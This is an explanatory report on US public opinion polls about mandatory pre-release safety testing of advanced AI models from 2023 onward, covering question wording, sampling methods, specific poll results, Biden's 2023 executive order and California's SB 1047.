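# US public support for mandatory safety testing of AI models before release, 2023 to 2025

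## What a testing mandate is and how polls ask about it

A testing mandate is a legal requirement that an AI company test a model for safety before releasing it. Congress has considered such a law, and since 2023 pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether they want one. National polls usually find about 60% to 80% in favour and far fewer opposed. Where a poll falls in that range depends a good deal on who would do the testing under the proposal described, what alternative the question offers, whether respondents hear an argument against the mandate, and whether they can answer "not sure".

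### What the law would require

Proposals of this kind cover the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which pollsters call "advanced", "most powerful" or "frontier" models. Testers look for dangerous abilities more than everyday mistakes, for example by trying to get a model to help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office, already evaluates AI systems for such risks and has reached agreements with several large companies to test their most advanced models, according to a question in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published results of a June 2026 poll.

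Companies can decline voluntary testing, but a mandate would require it. The federal government has so far preferred the voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to its measures instead of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

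The accord also provides for an audit, an outside check on whether a company's own controls work. Each company is to bring in an "independent external auditor", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). An auditor might find that a company tests its models carelessly, but does not have to test any models itself.

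Licences and government approval go further than a testing mandate. Under a bare mandate, a company must run the tests but can still decide for itself whether to release the product. Under government approval, officials review the evidence for a single product and decide whether it may go on the market, as they do with a new drug. A licence is a permission that a company must hold to carry on an activity at all, such as building advanced models, and a regulator can revoke it. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which reports a poll run and sponsored by the survey company Verasight, gives some indication of how much these differences matter to the public. Of the 1,690 adults questioned in June 2026, 89% favoured requiring independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% favoured letting the federal government block the release of a risky one.

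People also have views on who should do the testing. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey by the polling company Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security. In it 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently pick more than one.)

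Some widely quoted poll results are about policies related to mandatory testing. The advocacy group Demand Progress asked in September 2025 whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". That is a stricter requirement than testing, since a company could comply with a law that required only tests even if the results were alarming. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support and 9% oppose making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development. The proposal as reported mentions neither testing nor release, so the 86% is evidence of general support for rules but does not measure support for a testing mandate.

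### Three ways of asking

In a support-or-oppose question, the pollster describes one policy and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. Verasight's question on independent review is an example, and Demand Progress asked a similar question with the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure". Such questions are easy to understand, but they give respondents nothing to weigh against the policy. Some respondents may also express support out of a habit of agreeing. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes this habit in agree-or-disagree questions, where less educated and less informed respondents are more inclined to agree with any statement. Pew recommends offering a choice between alternative statements instead.

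In a forced-choice question, respondents pick between two or more competing policies. A testing mandate will get more support when the alternative is unpopular than when it is popular, even if respondents' views of the mandate itself don't change. Respondents who choose the alternative don't necessarily oppose testing, since they may think it is an excellent idea but prefer it to be voluntary.

A balanced-argument question gives the case for and against a policy before asking for a view. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland uses this format. Its survey of 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 found respondents receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured the regulations. Mentioning a drawback can have a large effect. In a January 2003 example from Pew, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq,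 but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Slower innovation is a much milder drawback, so mentioning it would probably reduce support for AI testing by less. Support measured after respondents hear objections is still a stronger result than the same level of support measured without them.

### Who answers, and how precise the answers are

Pollsters may sample adults (everyone aged 18 or over), registered voters, or likely voters, meaning those they expect to vote. Predicting who will vote can introduce additional error. The choice of population usually makes a modest difference to the results. In Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 76% of adults and 79% of registered voters answered "yes" to the question about proving systems safe, while 12% of adults and 10% of registered voters answered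 "unsure".

How a pollster finds respondents matters. A probability panel recruits people by random selection, typically from a list of postal addresses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey on AI that used a probability panel to poll 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Opt-in panels, which are common in polling on AI, consist of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for a reward. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Some panels, such as Verasight's, mix the two methods.

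*Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*, a Pew Research Center study, asked three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels the same questions in 2021 and compared the answers with official statistics. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30 the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points, which is a reason for care with any age breakdown from an opt-in poll. Pew attributed much of the error to "bogus respondents", who mostly click "yes" without trying to answer truthfully. About 8% of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Such respondents would inflate measured support on a yes-or-no question about AI testing.

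The margin of error is narrower than its name suggests. It gives the range within which a result could differ from the true figure through sampling chance alone, at a stated level of confidence (usually 95%). For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result *p*, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

and pollsters normally quote it for *p* = 0.5, where it is largest. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the standard benchmark: 1,067 people yield ±3 points. Weighting makes the true margin wider, and so does looking at a crosstab, meaning a result for one group such as Republicans or the under-30s, because fewer people are in it. Pollsters differ in whether they allow for weighting. Demand Progress's ±2.19 points for 2,000 adults is exactly what the formula gives with no allowance at all.

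Margins of error have a weak basis for opt-in panels, because nobody knows the chance that any given person had of being in the sample. Gallup states that such panels violate the assumptions behind a conventional margin of error. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, allows a precision figure for an opt-in sample only with a detailed description of the model that produced it (*Items for Immediate Disclosure*, 2026). Many published AI polls quote a margin without that description. Such a margin is best treated as the minimum error to expect.

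Polls also differ in how they count people who have no view. Verasight's published answers on testing and review add up to 100% without any "not sure", so everyone counted had taken a side. This helps explain why its 89% is above the usual range. Dividing supporters by supporters plus opponents gives the share of support among people with an opinion, which makes polls easier to compare. Demand Progress's 76% of adults then becomes 86%, much closer to Verasight's figure. But this measure can also make opinion look firmer than it is. When Verasight asked the same respondents whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, and included a no-opinion option, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

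### One survey, several answers

The effect of wording is easiest to see within a single poll, where the date, panel and weighting are the same. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll that allows this comparison, which the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. AIPI wrote and administered the questionnaire itself and reached 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels supplied by Cint. It weighted the results by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The margin of error is ±4.2 points, compared with about ±3.1 for a simple random sample of that size. AIPI probably allowed for weighting, though it does not explain the figure in its methodology.

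The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for caution on AI. In a funding appeal, it says that much of its focus is on reducing the risk of humanity losing control of AI systems, and that it uses polling to show elected officials what voters prefer. According to its website, its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate advocacy and lobbying organisation, the AI Policy Network. AIPI therefore has a stake in the answers to the questions it chooses, but that does not make its numbers wrong. It publishes its full wording, and says that YouGov got closely similar results in 2023 when it repeated a set of AIPI's questions. Under AAPOR's rules, pollsters should disclose the sponsor and the exact wording, and this report names the sponsor of every poll below.

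These are the June 2026 results (toplines, in pollsters' language, because they cover the whole sample) on testing and review:

| Key words of the question or option | Form | For | Against, or chose the rival | Not sure | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must "conduct safety tests before releasing these systems to the public" | Balanced-argument | 71% | 13% | 16% | 85% |
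| "formal safety review for advanced AI models" | Balanced-argument | 65% | 19% | 15% | 77% |
| "government safety testing on AI models" | Balanced-argument | 59% | 23% | 18% | 72% |
| Companies "required to submit them for government safety review", or voluntary review | Forced-choice | 65% | 22% | 14% | 75% |
| Government to "more actively review advanced AI models before release", or to focus on AI opportunity | Forced-choice | 69% | 19% | 12% | 78% |
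| Review "similar to how new drugs are reviewed", or light-touch oversight | Forced-choice | 68% | 20% | 12% | 77% |
| Government to "set clear safety standards", or company-led standards | Forced-choice | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |

Only the top row is a testing mandate in the plain sense. It covers a bill in Congress that would require companies to test their most powerful systems, which 71% supported and 13% opposed. Government testing of models for national security risks had 59% support and 23% opposition, but that question described cooperation that already exists, without mentioning any requirement. A formal review, which White House officials were then considering, had 65% support and 19% opposition. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on most of these items, and voters under 35 were less supportive of required review than other voters.

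The objections can hardly explain the 12-point gap between the top and bottom figures, because opponents in all three balanced-argument questions warned of slower innovation or development and too much government control or influence. The "not sure" answers do not explain it either, since the gap is just as wide among people with an opinion. More of Gallup's respondents chose government than chose each company, which counts against the explanation that people prefer testing by companies to testing by government experts. The word "require" may itself be attractive, or the bill's promise to stop "bad actors" from weaponising AI may have made the difference, but the poll cannot settle this.

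Question order is another possible explanation. In the published numbering, the government testing question comes before any other question on AI, and the question on the bill comes twenty places later. Between them are statements about losing control of AI and the need for an "off switch", and more than 80% of respondents agreed with each. Pew Research Center explains that earlier questions can provide context for later ones, so if AIPI asked its questions in the order it printed them, the earlier questions may have raised support for the bill.

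When AIPI asked people to choose between required and voluntary review, 65% chose required and 22% chose voluntary. This result is the most relevant to the policy dispute in Washington, because review is currently voluntary. AIPI described the two options without giving arguments for or against either. It also did not say what would happen if the government disliked what it found, so the 65% does not show how many people want officials to be able to block a release.

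A change in opinion cannot explain the spread between these results, which all come from one two-day survey. AIPI mentions splitting its sample for some topics, but the toplines show no reduced sample for any of these questions, so it seems that all 1,007 people answered all of them. Suppose instead that two separate polls, each with a margin of error of ±4.2 points, had put support at 71% and 61%. The ten-point drop would exceed the margin of error for the difference, which is about ±6 points, but that margin covers only random sampling error. Different questions produced a larger gap than this within one survey, so a ten-point gap between two polls with different wording is not evidence that opinion has changed. To measure change, pollsters have to repeat the same question, ideally at a similar place in the questionnaire and with the same kind of sample.

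## The first polls, in 2023

In 2023 pollsters asked much more often about regulating AI than about testing it before release. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for caution on AI, asked the questions closest to mandatory testing. In its July poll, 65% of voters supported a requirement to show that advanced models are safe before release, and 11% opposed it. In its December poll, 67% supported testing every model for biological weapons risk. Other pollsters mostly asked about related ideas, such as a federal AI agency or a voluntary promise to test.

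### From ChatGPT to the executive order

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by February 2023 it had 100 million monthly users, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. OpenAI's more capable GPT-4 and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, followed in March. Monmouth University (2023) found in late January that 60% of adults had heard of products like ChatGPT. But in October, AP-NORC (2023), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that only 26% had ever used an AI chatbot and that 54% had heard little or nothing about such tools. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in early August 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023).

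On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a set of commitments on AI, including internal and external security testing of their systems before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing meant red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. It was to cover misuse, risks to society and national security dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023).

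The eight commitments were non-binding, as Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) points out. They also applied only to models more powerful than the best in the industry at the time, according to JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* (2023). They therefore did not cover the chatbots people were already using.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 did create a legal duty, but it was a duty to report. The order told the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models give the government their red-team results. Its text, in the Federal Register (2023), initially set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for the tests. Until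 it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers:

- making biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use
- finding and exploiting flaws in software
- using software to influence real or virtual events
- the model replicating or spreading itself.

The reporting section did not set a pass mark or make release depend on the results. Companies complied at least in part. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) says they had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results. President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day back in office in 2025, according to CIO Dive.

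### A federal agency like the FDA

Monmouth University sponsored and conducted the earliest of these polls, from 26 to 30 January 2023. It telephoned a probability sample of 805 adults and asked whether they favoured a federal agency regulating the use of AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. Of those polled, 55% were in favour, 41% were opposed and 4% said they did not know. The margin of error, adjusted for weighting, was ±5.7 points.

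Monmouth did not mention testing, though its comparison to the FDA suggested testing before release, since the FDA approves a new drug only after the maker has tested it. Respondents may have wanted an agency for other reasons. Earlier in the same interview, for example, 73% said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy.

Other pollsters asked about an agency during the year, and their results differed much more on opposition than on support. AIPI's July poll found 56% of voters in favour, almost the same as Monmouth's figure, but only 14% opposed. The other 30% were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Monmouth's interviewers recorded "don't know" only when a respondent volunteered it. This suggests that many people without a firm view will say "oppose" when a pollster doesn't offer "don't know"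 as an answer. Vanderbilt University's *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023) is consistent with that explanation. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,006 adults for it in September, and the published results show 62% for an agency and 38% against, with no undecided group.

An April poll by the research group Rethink Priorities does not fit. It put nearly the same FDA question to 2,444 people online, and 70% said yes and 21% said no, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls updated until January 2024. Few respondents were undecided, yet support was 15 points higher than in Monmouth's poll. Opinion may have shifted in the eleven weeks between the two polls, when GPT-4 was released. The switch from telephone to online polling is at least as plausible an explanation, because people are under less pressure to pick a side online, and careless respondents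 tend to click "yes".

The progressive pollster Data for Progress asked likely voters the same question about a dedicated federal AI agency in March and September 2023. AI Impacts lists identical results for both polls, with 62% in support and 27% opposed. This is better evidence of the trend within 2023 than any comparison between different pollsters, and it suggests that support did not change.

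### AIPI's July and September polls

YouGov conducted the AI Policy Institute's first poll, surveying 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023. The poll ended on the day of the White House announcement. YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, race, education and region, according to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), and the margin of error was ±3.3 points.

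AI Impacts gives the wording of one proposal as "any advanced AI model should be required to demonstrate safety before they are released". After reading brief arguments, 65% of respondents supported it and 11% opposed it. Among those with an opinion, support was 86%. Like the Demand Progress question of 2025, the proposal goes further than a testing mandate. It also doesn't specify who would judge the demonstration, so it could mean approval by a regulator or a company publishing its own assurances.

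AIPI also asked about a package that would require organisations producing advanced models to have a licence, all advanced models to be evaluated for safety, and all models to be audited by independent experts. The package had 64% support and 13% opposition. The safety evaluation is a testing mandate, but the question did not measure support for it separately from support for the licence and the audit.

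Adding licences and audits seems to have made almost no difference to support, perhaps because licensing was itself popular. When the polling company Ipsos asked 1,120 people in April about requiring AI developers to obtain licences or certifications, 74% were in favour and 12% against, according to AI Impacts.

The AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reports a second YouGov poll, of 1,118 voters from 2 to 6 September, with a margin of error of ±3.2 points. In it, 64% supported a government organisation to audit AI and 14% opposed it. Voters therefore gave nearly the same answer to a safety requirement, a three-part licensing scheme and a public auditor. This suggests another explanation, that most of them were expressing a general wish for oversight and paying little attention to the details. But support still varied between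 proposals, ranging in July from 49% for a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research to 76% for labelling AI-generated images.

Neither of the AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) two announcements of the September results includes a question on testing before release. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, one of the two, reports that 66% wanted AI companies to reserve a board seat for government regulators. A board seat would give officials a voice inside a company but would not require it to test anything.

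### Ipsos on the voluntary commitments

On 24 July, three days after the White House announcement, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 adults online about the companies' promises. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that 77% supported companies committing to internal and external security testing. AI Impacts adds that 14% were opposed, and that the question specified testing before release. Testing was the most popular of the eight commitments in the poll, just ahead of telling users when AI has created something (76%) and reporting publicly on what systems can do (75%). Support for testing was higher among people who had recently used AI.

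The 77% approved of something companies had offered to do, so the figure doesn't measure support for mandatory testing. A person who dislikes regulation could welcome the offer because it makes a law less necessary. "Security testing" may also have made people think of hackers and stolen data more than of a model that helps someone build a weapon.

Ipsos asked whether Congress should turn the commitments into legal requirements, and 71% agreed while 16% disagreed, according to AI Impacts. The question covered all the commitments together. Besides testing, these included research on AI's risks to society, protecting model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft, and building AI to help with society's biggest challenges. Some people may have agreed mainly because they wanted labels on AI-generated content, and others may have disagreed because they objected to one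 commitment, even though they would have backed a law on testing alone.

Since 77% and 71% add up to 148%, at least 48% of the sample must have both supported the testing commitment and wanted the commitments made law, assuming everyone answered both questions. Those people presumably favoured mandatory testing. The true figure was probably a good deal higher, because people who like one safeguard tend to like another, but the published results do not show how much higher.

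A tendency to agree with survey statements could have inflated the 71%, but another result from the same sample suggests that respondents were paying attention. Only 48% agreed that they trusted the companies to keep their promises, and 42% disagreed. Support for a law also did not reflect much trust in regulators. In another Ipsos poll, in June, 27% trusted the federal government to regulate AI and 72% did not, according to AI Impacts.

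Of the July respondents, 32% were familiar with the news about the commitments, so most were reacting to the pollster's description. Ipsos drew the sample from its own online panel, from partner panels and from "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are visiting other websites. It reported a "credibility interval", a model-based measure of precision used instead of a margin of error, of ±3.8 points, or ±5.3 after adjusting for weighting.

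### After the executive order

Shortly before President Biden signed the order, the UK government was preparing to host a summit on AI safety. Its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the polling company Deltapoll to run a survey in nine countries, including 1,126 adults in the United States, from 9 to 13 October. *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports that most people in every country agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to ensure it is safe. Agreement ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore, with the United States in between. Fewer respondents supported evaluation by a government-backed institute, with 62% in favour in the UK and 51% in Japan. Deltapoll asked whether experts should test AI, not whether the law should require it.

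The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 1,132 registered voters on President Biden's order. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's* reports 69% support and 15% opposition. Asked to choose between two views on testing, 71% said that testing and monitoring of large training runs was important and that the government should strengthen it, while 10% said that such requirements placed undue restrictions on AI companies. The options were lopsided, because voters who thought the order had got testing about right had no natural answer.

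YouGov had conducted the July and September polls, but AIPI ran this one itself, using respondents from Lucid, an online marketplace for survey samples. AIPI weighted the sample to resemble the electorate it projected for 2024. The stated margin of error was ±3.8 points.

Ipsos asked about the provisions of Biden's executive order in its November Consumer Tracker survey. More than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe, according to Ipsos' *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI*. Companies may be free to ignore such standards, so this result also doesn't show support for a mandate.

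The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked the year's most specific question on mandatory testing in a poll of 1,222 people on 13 December. *Voters Support Bringing EU-Style AI Regulations to the US* reports that 67% supported requiring tests of all AI models before release to make sure that nobody could use them to create biological weapons. This requirement is narrower than most proposals because it covers a single risk, but it applies to far more models, since "all AI models" would, read literally, include spam filters.

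AIPI asked the biological weapons question along with others on the same frightening subject, including one about experiments with dangerous viruses. It also found that 68% were concerned that "bad actors" could use AI to create bioweapons. If those questions came first, they may have raised support for the tests. Support for testing, at 67%, was close to the 68% who were concerned.

In the same poll, 64% said that the United States needed rules similar to the European Union's AI Act, with testing requirements for powerful "foundational" models, which are general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Only 48% supported the EU passing the act, and 13% were against. The 39% who took neither side may have felt that European law did not concern them. The question on American rules also described them as putting safety ahead of speed, which probably appealed to respondents, since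 72% had told AIPI in July that they preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up.

The margin of error was ±4.2 points. AIPI calls the respondents "adults" in one place and "voters" in another, so it isn't clear which population the December figures describe. The two-point difference between July's 65% and December's 67% is not evidence of a rise, because the two polls asked different questions, used different suppliers of respondents and may have sampled different populations.

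### The polls that did not ask, and the people who did not say

Several of the year's best-known polls contain nothing on testing. AP-NORC asked in October about labelling AI-generated content and banning it from political advertisements. The regulatory questions that AI Impacts lists for Data for Progress are about an agency and openness over training data. The results it lists for Morning Consult's August poll of 2,203 people for the news outlet Axios cover enthusiasm, worry and whether humans could lose control of AI.

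YouGov's own polls asked about regulation in general and about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In early April, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it after reading a message in its favour. About a week later, YouGov asked a new sample a modified version of the question, and AI Impacts reports that 58% supported the pause and 23% opposed it. Support was 56% in June and 58% in August. The favourable message may therefore have raised support by about ten points, more than support changed over the following four months.

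In AIPI's July poll, 24% of voters were neither for nor against the proposal on showing that models are safe, and 23% took neither side on the package of licences, evaluations and audits. That level of indecision was normal for the time. When AP-NORC offered "neither favor nor oppose" as an answer, between 21% and 30% chose it on each of eight proposals about AI-generated content.

Even if every undecided voter in July had opposed the safety requirement, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 65% to 35%. The six-to-one ratio of supporters to opponents is much less reliable, because it leaves out undecided voters, and Monmouth's results suggest that many such people say "oppose" when pressed. The 2023 polls therefore support the claim that a clear majority wanted AI companies to do more to show their models were safe, but they are weaker evidence that hardly anyone objected.

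The table below lists the main results. Where a pollster's announcement gives no figure for people without a view, the last column shows the remainder after subtracting supporters and opponents from 100%. A dash means the announcement gives no opposition figure, so the remainder is unknown too.

| Date (2023) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Wording in brief | Support | Oppose | Not sure or neither |
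|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–30 January | Monmouth University | Itself | 805 adults, by phone | Federal agency to regulate AI as the FDA regulates drugs | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters, online | Federal agency to regulate AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |
| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters, online | Advanced models must "demonstrate safety" before release | 65% | 11% | 24% |
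| 18–21 July | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,001 voters, online | Licences, safety evaluations and independent audits | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| 24 July | Ipsos | Itself | 1,000 adults, online | Companies committing to security testing before release | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| 24 July | Ipsos | Itself | 1,000 adults, online | Congress to make all the voluntary commitments law | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| 2–6 September | YouGov | AI Policy Institute | 1,118 voters, online | Government organisation to audit AI | 64% | 14% | 22% |
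| 8–11 September | SSRS | Vanderbilt University | 1,006 adults | Federal agency to regulate AI | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| October | AIPI | AI Policy Institute | 1,132 registered voters, online | Make testing and monitoring of large training runs stronger, or such rules are undue restrictions | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 13 December | AIPI | AI Policy Institute | 1,222 adults or voters | Test all models for bioweapon risk before release | 67% | – | – |
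| 13 December | AIPI | AI Policy Institute | 1,222 adults or voters | US testing requirements similar to the EU's | 64% | – | – |

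## Polls in 2024, when a testing bill reached California's governor

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the most expensive AI models, but the governor vetoed it. Support for the bill ranged from 28% to 82% across polls, mainly because its advocates and opponents described it so differently. In the most thorough national poll of the year, 81% of voters wanted the government to require tests before release. However, that poll covered AI that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, and did not single out advanced models.

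### A survey that briefs voters first

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) surveyed 3,610 registered voters online from 16 to 23 February. Most pollsters ask for whatever opinion people already have. PPC gives its respondents information first, in what Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call a "policymaking simulation". For the question on testing it had four steps:

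1. Respondents read a briefing on recent advances in AI, its benefits and the concerns about it. They also read that a government can either act after a product has harmed someone or step in beforehand, as it does when it requires tests of new drugs.
2. They read the proposal, with examples of the AI programs it would cover.
3. They rated five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation, from "very convincing" to "very unconvincing".
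4. They read the proposal again, scored it from 0 ("not at all acceptable") to 10 ("very acceptable"), and then said whether they favoured or opposed it.

Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text of the survey, and PPC made changes in response.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 80.5% of respondents favoured and 19.3% opposed a proposal to require testing of new AI programs before general use. The proposal covered any program that would make decisions with significant effects on people, in areas including health care, banking, housing, education and employment. The government, or an independent tester it had verified, would check that the program followed regulations, protected data and had no unintended biases. A program that failed could not go into general use, so the proposal combined a testing mandate with government approval.

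Many respondents found the opposing arguments convincing. Two-thirds (66%) said this of the argument that federal officials would gain too much power and could write their own biases into the tests, and 59% of the argument that industry was already developing its own tests and could move faster than the government. But between 81% and 87% found each supporting argument convincing, and respondents felt more strongly about these. The most persuasive argument described a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. It was rated "very convincing" by 54%, while no opposing argument got more than 26% on that measure. The comparison was slightly uneven, because two of the supporting arguments described real people whom AI had harmed, while the opposing arguments were all general.

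Some of the support was lukewarm. On a 0-to-10 scale where 5 was labelled "just tolerable", about 71% scored the proposal above 5, so at least 10% of the sample must have favoured it while rating it tolerable at best.

PPC did not poll a comparison group without the briefing, so its survey cannot show exactly how much the briefing and arguments changed people's opinions. A YouGov poll a month later gives a rough idea. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) reports that 60% of 1,043 adult citizens wanted Congress to regulate algorithms in high-stakes decisions such as hiring, mortgage approval and health care, while 18% were opposed and 22% were not sure. Among those with an opinion, 77% were in favour, compared with 81% in PPC's survey, where almost everyone took a side. YouGov's question did not mention testing, but the comparison suggests that most of the gap between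 60% and 81% comes from YouGov's larger share of "not sure" answers.

The tests that the Program for Public Consultation (PPC) described were for breaches of regulations, bias and weak security in programs that decide on loans or insurance claims. The proposal would cover a simple program for sorting job applications but might not cover an advanced model that could help someone design a weapon. The 81% is good evidence that voters accept the principle of testing before release after hearing the case against it, but only indirect evidence of their views on advanced models. PPC also found support for letting the government audit such programs once they were in use (77%) and for creating a federal AI agency (74%) (*Nine Major Proposals for Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Both this survey and its follow-up (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) drew their samples from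 an opt-in panel.

### National polls in June

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked about the most advanced models in a poll of 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June. AIPI's announcement, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, reports that 80% preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying each new model before release, and 24% preferred to let companies regulate themselves. According to AIPI, the question forced voters to choose between four approaches. But these two figures alone add up to 104%, so respondents cannot each have picked only one.

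AIPI does not explain the sum, and it is unclear how the question worked. AIPI may have offered the approaches in pairs, as it did in January 2025 with a nearly identical description of the mandate. In that later poll, 73% chose the mandate over no regulation of AI systems, but only 58% chose it over a temporary ban on building larger systems (AIPI, 2025). If the June 2024 poll had the same design, the 80% may have chosen the mandate over a single unpopular alternative, and the 24% may come from a different pairing. Without knowing the design, it would be wrong to say that 80% of voters chose a mandate over every alternative.

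AIPI's announcement presents the 80% as support for mandatory "safety testing", but describes the option in terms of "safety measures" and certification, which is closer to a system of government approval. The poll covered testing more directly when AIPI asked voters to rank the priorities in a Senate plan for AI policy. Of those voters, 63% preferred requiring safety tests and evaluations of powerful systems, second to the 67% who preferred keeping AI away from adversaries. These percentages also overlap, and AIPI does not say how high a priority had to rank to count.

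Voters were much less sure about paying for tests. In *Voters like the Senate's AI 'road map,' with an asterisk*, Robertson (2024) reported for Politico that just over half supported federal funding to test advanced systems and 16% opposed it. That leaves about a third with no view. The poll's margin of error was ±5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of only 384 people.

Two polls at the end of June mentioned testing as part of a larger choice. Data for Progress (2024) surveyed 1,225 likely voters for a poll published by the advocacy group Accountable Tech. It described a proposal to spend nearly $32 billion of taxpayers' money on AI research, then asked whether Congress should withhold the money until it had passed laws requiring safety guidelines and third-party testing before products go on sale. Of those polled, 73% said it should, and 18% wanted Congress to fund the research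 regardless. However, 60% had just said they opposed the spending, and withholding the money was the closest option they had to rejecting it, whatever they thought of testing.

The other was an AIPI poll of 1,040 people, which TIME reported. Half wanted the United States to use its lead in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% preferred to build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. Neither option suited people who wanted strict testing at home but did not want to prevent powerful AI everywhere, which probably explains why the 50% figure is so low.

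### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have applied only to developers who spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimated cost of any known model at the time, according to The American Prospect. Those developers would have had to write a safety plan and test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. If the tests showed that the model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or shut down the power grid, the developers would have had to add reasonable safeguards. The bill did not make developers wait for government approval, so it was closer to a bare testing mandate than the proposals in the PPC and AIPI polls.

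The bill would have let California's attorney general sue a developer that had ignored its own plan or fallen short of the industry's best practice, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Versions of the bill also covered emergency shutdown, checks on cloud computing companies' customers and a new state body to oversee developers.

The state Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly passed the bill in late August. Google, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House. Elon Musk endorsed it. Anthropic, which had pressed for changes, concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

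On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. In its letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Chamber agreed that regulation to promote AI safety is "critical". But it objected that the bill required unrealistic guarantees, made companies liable even when they were not at fault, and imposed intrusive customer checks and shutdown requirements.

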